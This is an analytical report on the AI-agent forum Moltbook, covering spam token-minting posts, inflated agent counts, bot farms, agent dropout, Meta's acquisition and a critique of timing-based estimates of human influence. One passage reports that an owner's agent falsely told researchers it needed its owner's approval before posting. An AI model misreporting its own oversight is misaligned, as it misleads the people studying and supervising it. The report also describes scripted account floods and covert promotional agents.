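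Keyword searches measure the famous themes more crudely. *The Moltbook Illusion* counts a post as anti-human if it contains "humans are", which would include a remark that humans are asleep. It counts a post as being about consciousness if it contains "existence".

The largest topic group in *Let There Be Claws*, with 644 posts, consists of Chinese-language posts about agents and identity, many of them greetings. Another 333 posts discuss agent memory, and 291 are "hello world" introductions. One agent, MizukiAI, wrote 413 posts with the same title, "Help my dream come true - uwu queen". Such repetition was common. According to an early count cited in *The Moltbook Illusion*, about a third of all messages were copies of a few templates.

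Studies disagree about whether posts stayed on their submolt's topic. Li and colleagues found that 73 percent of posts in the philosophy submolt were about identity and consciousness, and that 70 percent in the trading submolt were about tokens and markets. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of the 863 submolts with at least ten posts, 92.5 percent were a mixture of nearly everything. They counted no posts about travel in m/travel, and the main topic they found in m/philosophy was AI and technology. Part of the disagreement is probably due to labeling, since a post asking whether language models are conscious could be labeled as either consciousness or AI. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data also run five weeks longer, and the submolts may have become more mixed in that time.

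### Token-minting messages

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 Moltbook posts between 27 January and 9 March. One submolt, m/general, held 831,889 of them, or 63.4 percent. Automated token-minting messages made up 64.1 percent of the posts on m/general, or about 533,000 messages. These were roughly 41 percent of all the posts collected.

Minting a cryptocurrency token means creating new units of it. A typical minting message reads {p:mbc-20, op:mint, tick:claw, amt:100}. An account that posts this claims 100 new units of the token with the ticker symbol CLAW, which follows a set of rules called mbc-20. The message is meant for software that keeps track of the tokens, and contains nothing for another agent to discuss. A short script can post it repeatedly without a language model.

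In the early data of *Let There Be Claws*, minting messages formed three of the ten largest topics. They became far more common on 11 and 12 February, a week after the Wall Street Journal's story, when posting rose to 148,897 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000. On 14 February Moltbook added a line to skill.md forbidding cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, and the daily number of cryptocurrency posts there dropped by 83 percent. But in the week after 25 February, when the arithmetic puzzle was introduced, such posts made up 53.1 percent of m/general. Moltbook's spam label covered only 131,657 posts over the whole period, so it must have missed at least 400,000 minting messages.

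Spam only partly explains why m/general was so large. It already held 70.2 percent of the posts that Li and colleagues studied, which date from before the flood of spam. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026), a study of 4,707 technology posts from 28 to 31 January, found 63.5 percent of them there, on a wide range of technical subjects. Most agents seem to have copied Moltbook's example commands, which all posted to m/general. Without the minting messages, m/general would still have about 38 percent of all posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate about 23 percent, but they subtract the messages only from m/general's count and not from the total.

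### Screenshots and the full record

When Willison wrote about Moltbook on 30 January, its home page showed 3,130 posts, about 0.25% of the number Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by 9 March. Alexander made his first selection from the same small set, and both men chose posts they liked. People reading their articles, or looking at the pictures on X, saw a forum of articulate and often funny agents preoccupied with memory, owners and the nature of their own minds.

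Minting commands were the most common kind of post in the Passau collection. Other posts included greetings and copies of earlier messages. More than half of all posts received no comments. Posts that drew a response averaged 147 words, compared with 34 for those that didn't, so a reader who followed the discussions would have seen unusually long posts. The typical submolt contained two posts.

The dates explain much of the difference, but not all. *welcome to moltbook* describes a visit on 31 January, one day after Alexander's selection and well before the flood of minting messages, and it already calls the posts "normal and imitative and performative". The screenshots were a fair guide to what agents wrote about in the first week, but not to how good or varied the posts were.

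## How many agents took part, and how long did they stay?

Most of the 1.6 million agents in the Wall Street Journal's story never posted on Moltbook. The site's running total of agents counted registered accounts. On 2 February, when the total was about 1.6 million, Luo and colleagues collected every account with at least one post and found 20,894, or 1.3 percent. Including accounts that only commented would raise that share somewhat.

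Gulf News' *What is Moltbook?* reported that the site displayed totals of 1,562,349 agents and 113,360 posts, or about one post for every fourteen agents. Most of the accounts that never posted probably had no agent running them, since an agent that visited Moltbook would have been working through a checklist that included posting.

A script could register accounts over and over, and Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at the cloud security company Wiz, tried it. Huamani reports that Nagli had his own agent register a million accounts, while the Daily Wire puts the number at about 500,000. The two figures may come from different days. Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million in minutes. If Moltbook's total included his accounts, they made up between a third and two-thirds of the headline figure.

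### Counting the agents that wrote something

Better counts come from researchers who downloaded the forum's contents. Two data sets cover much more than the first week. Both teams used a crawler, a program that repeatedly requests a site's newest posts and saves them.

By 9 March, Zerhoudi's Passau team had collected 108,490 agent profiles, 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. The crawler missed some replies deep inside long discussions, so the team crawled 7,243 of the busiest threads again.

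*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than eight months of activity on the forum, up to 6 October. Its data set has 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments. It includes essentially every post from the launch weeks but only about 85 percent of new posts from June onward, and it is missing some comments on the oldest posts.

| Date (2026) | Count | What it counts | Source |
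|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.5 to 1.6 million | Registered accounts | Moltbook's own total |
| Early February | About 17,000 | Human owners in Moltbook's database | Wiz |
| 2 February | 20,894 | Agents with at least one post | Luo and colleagues |
| 10 February | 55,932 | Authors over two weeks | *The Moltbook Illusion* |
| 9 March | 120,811 | Accounts with at least one post | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
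| 6 October | 184,909 | Agents with at least one post or comment | De Marzo and colleagues |

De Marzo and colleagues put their 184,909 active agents at about 12 percent of registered accounts. That figure is too high because they divided an October count by a February total. Registrations kept rising, and in early June Moltbook's home page listed 2,895,874, which would make the share about 6 percent.

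The two large data sets are not quite consistent. De Marzo and colleagues count about 124,000 active agents in the busiest week, more than the 120,852 the Passau team found in 40 days. The Passau total probably leaves out many accounts that only commented. It includes 120,811 agents that posted, so only 41 would have commented without ever posting, which is hard to believe on a forum with five times as many comments as posts.

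### Eighty-eight agents per owner

The best-known correction to the headline figure of 1.5 million registered agents came from Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. In a database that Moltbook had left exposed, the company found that these agents had about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each.

The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't mean that the typical owner ran dozens of bots. If 16,999 owners had one agent each and the last owner had registered the other 1,483,001, the average would still be 88. Nagli's test may have distorted the real average in the same way. Without a million accounts of his, it falls to 29. Nagli himself did think that much of the activity might come from people operating fleets of bots, according to the Daily Wire.

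Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for owners who had claimed several agents through X. Of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, only 8 were linked to more than one.

The two results are compatible if most registered accounts had no owner attached. Wiz divided all the accounts in the database by the number of owners, so unclaimed accounts raised its average. The Passau comparison excludes them because they have no linked X account. Nearly every claimed agent could therefore have a different owner even though the average over all accounts was 88 per owner. Wiz also looked at the database earlier, around the start of February. The Passau data run to 9 March, by which time there were about six times as many linked X accounts as Wiz had found owners.

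The sources establish only part of this explanation. Luo and colleagues state that the vast majority of registered agents had never posted. None of these sources gives the number of unclaimed accounts in early February, or shows how the 1.5 million were spread across the 17,000 owners. As indirect evidence, 17,745 of the agents that had posted by 2 February had a linked X account. That is close to Wiz's number of owners, and about what one would expect if each owner had one working agent. Moltbook's home page later began to show verified agents separately, and in early June it listed 206,839, or 7 percent of all registered accounts. Moltbook had changed its verification rules by then, so the June figure is weak evidence about February.

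Luo and colleagues explain the silent accounts differently. They write that Moltbook created an agent automatically when an owner registered, and that many owners never set theirs up. This may explain some of the accounts, but it can't explain most of them, because there would have to be about as many owners as agents.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from the Passau data that Moltbook had no bot farms. The data do rule out X accounts with many agents, but one person could still have run many agents by opening many X accounts. The typical linked account had no followers, and 71.1 percent had neither a profile picture nor a biography. Luo and colleagues found something similar in the first week. They retrieved 17,739 X profiles and up to ten recent posts from each, leaving out replies and reposts. For 6,989 of the profiles, they found either no posts or only messages claiming an agent. Some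 of these owners may have joined X just to claim an agent, and others may have had many accounts.

### Growth and decline

About 200 agents a day were active at the start of the Passau data. The daily number passed 15,000 in early February and peaked at 33,790 on 11 February. In the longer data set, weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch. That week included about two-thirds of all the agents De Marzo and colleagues recorded in more than eight months.

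The largest wave of newcomers arrived just after the Journal's story. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 24,478 new agents in the week before 8 February and 68,629 in the week after. Agents that joined in the earlier week averaged 33 actions on their first day, mostly comments, while those that joined in the later week averaged 4, nearly all posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the change to a rule Moltbook introduced on 8 February, which limited agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The rule can't be the whole explanation, since newcomers averaged less than one comment. Token-minting messages also flooded the forum in the second week, and many of the newcomers were probably scripts set up to mint tokens. If so, the peak of 124,000 includes them, because De Marzo and colleagues filtered out posts with spam in the comments but not minting messages.

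Comment totals are an even worse guide to how many agents took part. On a single day between 4 and 6 February, the forum gained 2.2 million comments, about a third of all the comments in the Passau data. *The Moltbook Illusion* traces 32 percent of the comments it studied to four accounts, so a few accounts could produce numbers like these. The problem continued after the launch. De Marzo and colleagues found that about half of the comments they had stored were on the 33,578 posts they identified as flooded by spam bots, 0.8 percent of all posts.

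The number of posts also depended heavily on Moltbook's rules. It rose by 160 percent in the week after 25 February, when Moltbook introduced the arithmetic puzzle and made it easier for agents to follow one another. It fell by 48 percent in the few days after Moltbook rewrote its checklist around 1 March.

The number of active agents dropped sharply after the first few weeks, then fell slowly. By October it was less than a tenth of its peak, or at most about 12,000 a week. De Marzo and colleagues describe the early burst as a passing effect of the launch. By the end, only a few tens of new agents became active each day, compared with almost 10,000 a day in the week after 8 February.

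The forum still received roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day in early October. The crawler was missing some posts by then, so the true number of posts may have been nearer 12,000 a day. Those gaps are much too small to explain a tenfold fall in the number of agents.

### How long agents stayed

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted an agent as stopped if it had done nothing in the final two days of their data. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, 49,891, or 92.7 percent, had stopped. The other 67,043 agents, more than half of the total, had fewer than five posts and comments combined. The study also reports that 96.5 percent of agents had stopped posting, a figure that may include these less active ones.

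Two days is a longer silence for an OpenClaw agent than for a person, because the agent wakes 96 times in that period by default. But an agent can wake and write nothing, so some of those counted as stopped may only have been quiet.

The study's comparison with Reddit makes Moltbook's retention look worse than it should. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that Reddit communities keep roughly 50 to 60 percent of new users beyond the first week. An agent that joined Moltbook on 1 February and posted every day until 1 March would count as retained by that standard, but the study counts it as stopped. Moltbook's dropout rate was clearly high, but we can't tell from these two figures how much higher it was than Reddit's.

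Owners' decisions probably explain the dropout figure better than agents' behavior does. An agent keeps visiting Moltbook as long as its timer runs and its checklist mentions the site. When it stops, the most likely reason is that its owner has switched it off, removed the Moltbook lines from the checklist or stopped paying for the model.

Moltbook itself may have caused some of the dropout. Among the agents that stopped, the largest group last appeared around 1 and 2 February. Moltbook had reset all API keys after the breach of 31 January, and an agent without a new key could no longer post. The arithmetic puzzle may have shut out others later.

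### Meta's purchase

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price. The Passau data end the day before, so the dropout they show was not a reaction to the sale. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division under Alexandr Wang. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that they were expected to start on 16 March.

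Meta's stated reasons for acquiring Moltbook had little to do with what the agents had written. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, adds that Meta expected "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses".

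*Follow-up*, a post on a developers' forum, quotes Meta vice president Vishal Shah describing a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". The post promotes a competing registry, so it is a weak source, but the quotation fits Meta's other statements. Moltbook had barely achieved what Shah described, since Wiz had found only one owner for every 88 accounts in February. Meta may have wanted Moltbook's founders as much as the site itself, since OpenAI had hired Steinberger only a month earlier.

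Moltbook changed its terms of service within a week of the sale. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reports that the new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents did and set a minimum age of 13. Moltbook also reportedly cancelled all existing API keys. An agent could get a new key only after its owner accepted the terms and passed a check that they were human. Owners still signed up through X rather than one of Meta's own social networks.

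Internal messages at Meta suggested the site would stay open for the time being, according to Particle.news' *Meta Buys Moltbook, Bringing AI-Agent Network Into Superintelligence Labs*. Moltbook was still taking posts in October. In June, its home page listed 206,839 verified agents, more than De Marzo and colleagues had seen post or comment by then, so even some agents with verified owners seem never to have written anything.

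## How much of it did people write or order?

People typed some of Moltbook's posts and ordered many others, but nobody knows what share of the total either kind makes up. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents and their owners led from the University of Chicago, notes that Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post. Researchers have had to rely on indirect signs, mainly when accounts posted. The best-known estimate based on timing is that 54.8 percent of active agents were under human influence, but the method has trouble distinguishing posts prompted by a person from posts triggered by a timer.

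### How a person can be behind a post

The simplest way for a person to write a Moltbook post is to type it and send it with an agent's API key, without involving a language model. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tried this soon after the launch. ChatGPT gave him the commands for registering an account, which he pasted into his laptop's terminal, and he could then post as an agent. Until Moltbook secured its exposed database, outsiders could also post from other people's accounts.

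An owner can also decide what the agent writes about and leave the wording to the model. Lai and colleagues interviewed eleven owners, identified only by letters, in July and August 2026. Six of them passed on written answers from their agents. J's agent described its job as "stealth evangelism". It was supposed to bring up the problem that agents can make plans but can't act in the physical world, and to mention J's product only when another agent asked for a solution. J set the strategy, while the agent picked the threads and wrote the posts. Someone reading one would probably have thought the agent was troubled by having no body.

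Another owner, K, gave an agent selected material from a private daily briefing, which the agent never saw in full. K required each post to start with a current event, followed by a historical precedent, a named thinker's idea and a question. Software deleted any draft that broke these rules, and the agent reported that most of its drafts never appeared. E had spent months discussing books and ideas with his agent but, according to the agent, gave it no topics and didn't review its posts.

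Agents' accounts of how much their owners control their posts aren't reliable. H's agent told the researchers that it couldn't reply on Moltbook without its owner's approval, and said this approval made its freedom possible. H said there was no such step. The agent posted automatically every three hours.

Lai and colleagues also surveyed 53 owners. Fifty had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. About half had given the agent material of their own. These owners are not representative of the whole forum. The researchers invited only people whose agents had lasted for weeks and wrote unusually distinctive posts, so the survey was unlikely to include owners who installed an agent and soon forgot about it. Fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable response.

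People can also post with scripts, which can produce far more text than typing. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of 228,684 posts from the forum's first seventeen days, describes two accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman, probably run by the same person. On 31 January they published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them within a single minute, although Moltbook nominally limited each agent to one post every half hour. Most of the posts sought karma by offering to trade upvotes, though they also included the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans".

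In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li counted 131,399 comments from four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Nearly all the comments were posted on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator ran all four. Li counts it as evidence against a single operator that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, but one person could easily produce that variety by using a range of prompts.

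These four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments Li had collected at that stage. Li's final collection holds 447,043 comments, only 11.6 percent of the 3.86 million posted by 10 February, and it over-represents busy threads for the last few days. The four accounts' collected comments make up 3.4 percent of the 3.86 million. Their true share could be higher, because they may also have written some of the comments Li didn't collect.

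Some of the most alarming posts may never have been on Moltbook. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, traced three widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to accounts whose owners were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. These screenshots can't establish how common fakes were, because there were only three and Stewart picked them for their popularity. But they show that readers on X could be misled in ways that no analysis of Moltbook's own data would detect.

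### Ning Li's timing study

Li's main method relies on the heartbeat. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner is likely to prompt an agent at irregular times. Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts from 27 January to 10 February. For every account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Li left out comments because an agent may write them in reaction to others.

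Suppose one agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the CoV is 0.18. A second agent also posts five times, but with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.2 hours, so the CoV is 1.3. The first agent would count as autonomous under Li's thresholds, and the second as human-influenced.

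| CoV | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Could be either |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Adding the rows gives the two figures in the study's summary, 15.3 percent autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced. Both are shares of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 46,094 accounts, or 82 percent, posted too rarely to get a score, so Li's method identifies human influence in 5,387 of all 55,932 accounts, just under 10 percent.

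These figures come from a revised version of the study, as an earlier version covered only ten days. The autonomous share hardly changed between the two, but only because observing the same accounts for longer lowered it by 4.7 percentage points while new accounts raised it by 4.6. Another result reversed, and in the revised version threads started by human-influenced accounts attract more comments on average than threads started by autonomous ones (24 against 15). Li completed the work in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

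### What an unattended agent would score

An agent that wakes on a timer doesn't have to post every time. Moltbook's checklist had it read the feed and post if it had something to say. Suppose it posts with probability *p* at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before. The average wait between posts is then 1/*p* heartbeats, and the standard deviation is √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

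CoV = √(1 − *p*).

The CoV doesn't depend on the length of the heartbeat. It falls below 0.5, the cutoff for counting as autonomous, only if an agent posts on more than three out of four visits (*p* > 0.75). An agent that posts on half its visits has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth of them has a CoV of 0.95. Li's middle category should therefore contain many agents that nobody was prompting.

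This model can't explain the human-influenced category, because √(1 − *p*) never exceeds 1, but two events during the study could easily have pushed unattended agents above that threshold.

The first was the change to Moltbook's checklist on 5 February, which cut the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that started on 3 February and posted on every visit would post every four hours for two days, leaving 12 gaps, and then every half hour for five days, leaving 240. Its mean gap would be 40 minutes and the standard deviation about 45 minutes, for a CoV of 1.12. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, even though it only followed the schedule.

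The second was the shutdown after the security breach. If an agent posts every four hours for three days, loses access for 44 hours, and then resumes the same schedule for two days, it has 30 equal gaps and one long one, which gives a CoV of 1.34. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing this one. An unattended agent that was active both before and after the shutdown would often have counted as human-influenced because of that gap.

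Li's results for shorter periods support this concern. In three-day windows, the share of autonomous accounts was 9.2 percent just before the shutdown, 47.9 percent just after the restart and 39.3 percent at the end of the study. The last two figures are far above the overall 15.3 percent, which Li attributes partly to accounts that look regular for a few days but less regular over a longer period. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the autonomous share depends heavily on the length of the period measured.

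The 9.2 percent figure deserves more weight than the headline figure. It comes from the days when most of the famous posts appeared, and the shutdown can't have caused it if the window ended before the shutdown began. People who had just installed an agent were probably giving it instructions constantly. But the other 91 percent includes accounts in the middle category, so people weren't necessarily prompting all of them.

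The CoV is also less reliable for accounts with few posts. An account with five posts has only four gaps between them, and the CoV of four gaps can't exceed 2 however erratic they are, so the account can never fall in Li's most irregular category. A single late post can also change its category.

### Irregular machines and regular people

Zerhoudi and colleagues at Passau ran a similar test on the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their data, and found irregular timing in 99. Yet these accounts were plainly automated. Most typically left less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A script that sends comments in bursts, with waits between them, also has very irregular timing as measured by the coefficient of variation (CoV).

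Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and called an account irregular at a CoV of 0.7, while Li used only posts and ignored gaps of less than a second. Because of these differences, the Zerhoudi result doesn't show that Li misclassified these particular accounts, but it does undermine the assumption that irregular timing is a sign of a person at the keyboard.

A low score is equally ambiguous, as Li acknowledges. An owner can order an agent to advertise something at every heartbeat, and it will look autonomous. In Li's data, one of the groups of posts with the most regular timing consists of messages about minting the CLAW token, and 64 percent of them came from accounts classed as autonomous. Somebody presumably set those accounts up to mint tokens. The timer made their posts regular, but it's odd to treat them as examples of what agents write when left alone.

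Lai and colleagues needed a way to select agents running on a schedule, and their test gave nearly the opposite result to Li's. Of 38,199 accounts with at least ten posts or comments and at most one silence longer than a week, they found that 30,076 (79 percent) had regular timing. They took the logarithms of the gaps and measured how far a typical one was from the median. Unlike the CoV, this measure is largely unaffected by a few very long gaps. An agent that kept repeating the second agent's pattern in the worked example, with three gaps of an hour and one of 13 hours, would score as perfectly regular.

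That test is probably too lenient to show that a timer was running. If the researchers used natural logarithms, an account that posted at completely random moments would score about 0.77 and pass, because the limit is 1.0. The figures of 15 and 79 percent mostly show how much the answer depends on the definition of "regular". They aren't lower and upper limits on the same quantity, because the two studies also cover different periods and choose accounts differently.

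Luo and colleagues looked at when posts appeared, because accounts run by people should post less at night, while accounts run on timers can post at any hour. Posts in their data were spread almost evenly around the clock, and 26.9 percent appeared between midnight and 8 a.m. on the US East Coast. This is weak evidence of automation because the agents' owners live all over the world, and those hours are afternoon and evening in Beijing.

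### The shutdown as a test

Li had no set of posts known to come from people, so could not check the classification directly. In two indirect checks, neither signs of a human assignment, such as promotional wording, nor owners with suspicious-looking X accounts were more common in one timing category than another. Li concludes that these signs measure different things from timing and relies on the shutdown to validate the method.

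Because Moltbook reset every API key, human-influenced accounts were expected to return in a different pattern from autonomous ones. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent "overall". The source of the 36.9 percent figure is unclear, since the main results put 54.8 percent of accounts in the irregular categories.

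An early return probably shows that an owner was paying attention. But an unattended agent couldn't post without a new key, so its silence after the reset doesn't show who had been choosing its words before. The test is also circular, because an account that was active before the shutdown and returned immediately has a long gap in its record that makes it look irregular.

The study is also inconsistent about who came back first. In one passage, Li writes that human-influenced accounts led the return. In another, Li explains the 47.9 percent autonomous share after the restart by saying that agents on a heartbeat needed no reconfiguration and resumed before their human operators did.

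Li's dates for the outage are also inconsistent. The methods section lists Moltbook as offline from 17:35 GMT on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours, but the rest of the paper gives 44 hours. A start at 17:35 on 1 February would give 44 hours, so the start date may be wrong by a day. 10a Labs' data also supports the later start, because it includes 511 posts that Hackerclaw and thehackerman published after 17:35 on 31 January.

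Even a 44-hour shutdown would have covered all of 2 February, but Li's data include 101 comments from the four flooding accounts on that day. Moltbook may have gone down only partly, or come back for a while before going down again. Li's comparisons of posts before and after the shutdown end the first period at 17:35 on 31 January. If the forum stayed open for another day, the comparisons leave out a day of posts from the height of the launch.

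### Where the six viral themes came from

Li also traced six themes from news coverage. For each one, Li found the first post or comment containing certain keywords, checked the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First match, Greenwich time | First author's timing | Share before and after shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
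| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably human |
| Church of Molt | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed | 0.43% to 0.06% | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not reported | Not classified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook |
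| Secret languages | Not reported | Not classified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Unclear |

Li concludes from this that the posts about consciousness, religion and hostility to humans were probably performances by people using agents as intermediaries. The study's summary overstates the evidence by tracing four of the six themes to accounts with irregular timing, when the results section has only three. The first account to post about the fourth theme, hostility to humans, had a CoV of 0.881. An unattended agent would have the same CoV if it posted on slightly more than one in five visits.

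The first post to contain a keyword needn't be the origin of a theme. The post Li identifies as the first about consciousness discusses error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li's keywords include "existence" as well as "conscious". Nothing links it to Dominus's post about experiencing or simulating experience, or to the thousands of others on the subject. Agents built on the same few models could have started writing about consciousness independently. Language models write fluently about all three fields the post covers, so it could be a model's unprompted work, although Li considers it too sophisticated for that.

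This method suits the Church of Molt better because the Church had a founder. The first match is the announcement that the Church was open and 63 prophets' seats remained. The irregular timing of the account that posted it is consistent with a person giving the agent orders. It is also consistent with the owner's claim that the agent did everything while he slept, since an unattended account active before and after the shutdown could easily score as irregular. The study gives no exact score for this account, and its comment that the absurd humour looks human is only an impression.

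Li treats the large declines after the shutdown as strong evidence of human involvement. Posts matching the anti-human keywords fell from about one in 230 to about one in 1,700. Under the study's rules, a theme counts as probably human if its share falls by more than half, even when the timing of the theme's first author is unclear. Li classifies hostility to humans as probably human on this basis. The phrase "my human" also fell by more than half, but Li makes an exception because Moltbook's instructions used it.

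There are simpler explanations for the declines. Many agents from the first week never returned after the reset, so any subject they had favoured would have become rarer, whether or not their owners had suggested it. Casual social posts also fell by 60 percent, while technical ones rose by a third and promotional content grew from 20 to 28 percent of the total. A theme could lose half its share because other kinds of accounts had joined. The decline is therefore weak evidence of who came up with the idea, but hostility to humans was always rare and soon became much rarer.

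### Do agents write like their owners?

An owner can influence a post without ordering it, and Luo and colleagues' comparison of 10,659 agents with their owners gives an idea of how much. They combined each agent's posts from the first week into one text and up to ten of its owner's recent X posts into another, then measured 43 features of both, including mentions of cryptocurrency, negative tone and the number of capital letters.

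For each feature, the researchers ranked all the owners and all the agents and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the agents fell in the same order as their owners, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The correlations were positive and statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features. To check that this wasn't just because everyone on Moltbook liked the same subjects, they reassigned the agents to random owners 10,000 times. The real pairs were more alike than the random ones on the same 37 features.

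The resemblance was weak, with a median correlation of 0.07 and a high of 0.17, for the proportion of capital letters. Squaring the correlations gives a rough measure of how much variation the two rankings share, about half a percent for the typical feature and 3 percent for the strongest. In another test, a program converted all of each author's text into numbers representing its meaning. Real pairs had an average similarity of 0.288, against 0.205 for random pairs.

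These figures probably understate the resemblance somewhat. Ten short posts give only a rough measure of a person, and the median agent had written just two. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.15 between the same person's writing styles on two platforms. By that standard, the agents resembled their owners a fair amount.

Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to disagree, concluding that agents rarely inherit their creators' identities, but their evidence comes from profiles. Owners described themselves with words like "founder" and agents with words like "helpful", and the overlap was only 1.9 percent. According to Luo and colleagues, the agent writes its own profile when it registers. An agent could easily describe itself in standard terms and still resemble its owner slightly in its posts.

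How the resemblance came about is less certain. Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that the owners' posts on X all predate their agents, which would rule out any influence of the agent on the owner. But according to their data section, they collected each owner's most recent posts on 7 February, including any written after the agent joined Moltbook. They removed the standard messages for claiming an agent, but an owner who spent that week posting enthusiastically about AI agents would still appear to match an agent that wrote about them too. Some owners may even have posted their agents' drafts on X, as H's agent said its owner did.

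The correlations may exist because some owners wrote their agents' posts themselves. To test this, Luo and colleagues removed the 2,142 agents that posted at irregular intervals (a CoV above 1.0), a fifth of the sample. Significant correlations remained for 32 of the 37 features, and their sizes hardly changed. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because at least half the agents had no more than two posts, too few to tell from timing whether a person was operating the account.

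Among agents with no public description, 33 of the 37 features still showed a significant correlation between agent and owner. This doesn't prove that agents absorbed their owners' habits through everyday use, because private configuration files could also explain it. But pairs that were alike in emotional tone, for example, also tended to be alike in other respects, such as style. If the resemblance came only from owners telling their agents to write about a topic such as cryptocurrency, it would probably be more limited.

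Lai and colleagues' survey also suggests that owners' tastes matter. Among owners of agents with more varied output, 69 percent judged their agents by originality, compared with 39 percent of the other owners. This difference just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance and is one of many comparisons among only 53 people, so it needs repeating on a larger group.

If Luo and colleagues are roughly right, sorting accounts into human and autonomous leaves out much of what happened. An agent could start on its timer while its owner slept and write about trading because the owner had discussed trading with it all week. Nobody ordered that post, but another owner's agent would probably have written something else. 10a Labs calls this arrangement, in which people write instructions and software carries them out among other agents, "delegated agency". Its report goes too far in saying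 that the human creator determines what an agent believes and which topics it discusses. Correlations of 0.07 are weak, so the model, the checklist and the other posts in the feed could also have shaped much of what agents wrote.

### What share can be attributed to people?

In the loosest sense, people ordered nearly everything, since somebody had to tell each agent to join or set up each script. Under a narrower definition, the only firm numbers are for scripts. Hackerclaw and thehackerman account for 3.1 percent of the posts in 10a Labs' collection. Token-minting messages, which a simple script can send, made up about 41 percent of all posts by 9 March. People were responsible for those messages but probably didn't write them one by one.

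There is no comparable figure for posts that people typed or dictated. Rogers's experiment shows that people could do this, and a few owners had an obvious interest in what their agents promoted, such as the one whose messaging app eudaemon_0 recommended. Such an interest is a good reason to suspect that an owner was involved in a particular post, but it doesn't apply to the thousands of agents that had nothing to sell. Li's 54.8 percent doesn't show that people wrote or ordered those agents' posts either, because it would include many unattended agents even if every calculation were correct.

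*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) does not separate the posts that people wrote or ordered from the rest. It notes that one person may control several agents and that some content may come from people imitating agents, so it treats its findings as patterns on Moltbook and does not claim that they show how independent agents behave.

Better evidence is on the owners' computers, in the session transcripts that OpenClaw saves. These would normally show whether a post followed the standard heartbeat message or an instruction from the owner. A few hundred transcripts from randomly chosen agents would give a better estimate than any analysis of timing. Owners might be reluctant to share them, though, because by default they also contain the owners' private conversations with the agent.

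## Why did agents write about consciousness, religion and revolt?

An agent could write about its own existence without anyone dictating the post. Scott Alexander asked his copy of Claude to take part in Moltbook, apparently without giving it a subject, and reported in Astral Codex Ten that its comments were much like the others. In one comment, it related another agent's post about the gap between sessions to its own work that day, debugging files for one of his projects. When he asked whether it had meant what it wrote, it answered that its posts were "not purely performative", but that it couldn't be certain what lay behind them.

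The themes seem to come mainly from the models' training. Agents also read in OpenClaw's files that they have a soul and start each session without their memories, which probably contributed. Moltbook's own instructions probably affected how often agents posted more than what they posted about.

### Moltbook's topic suggestions

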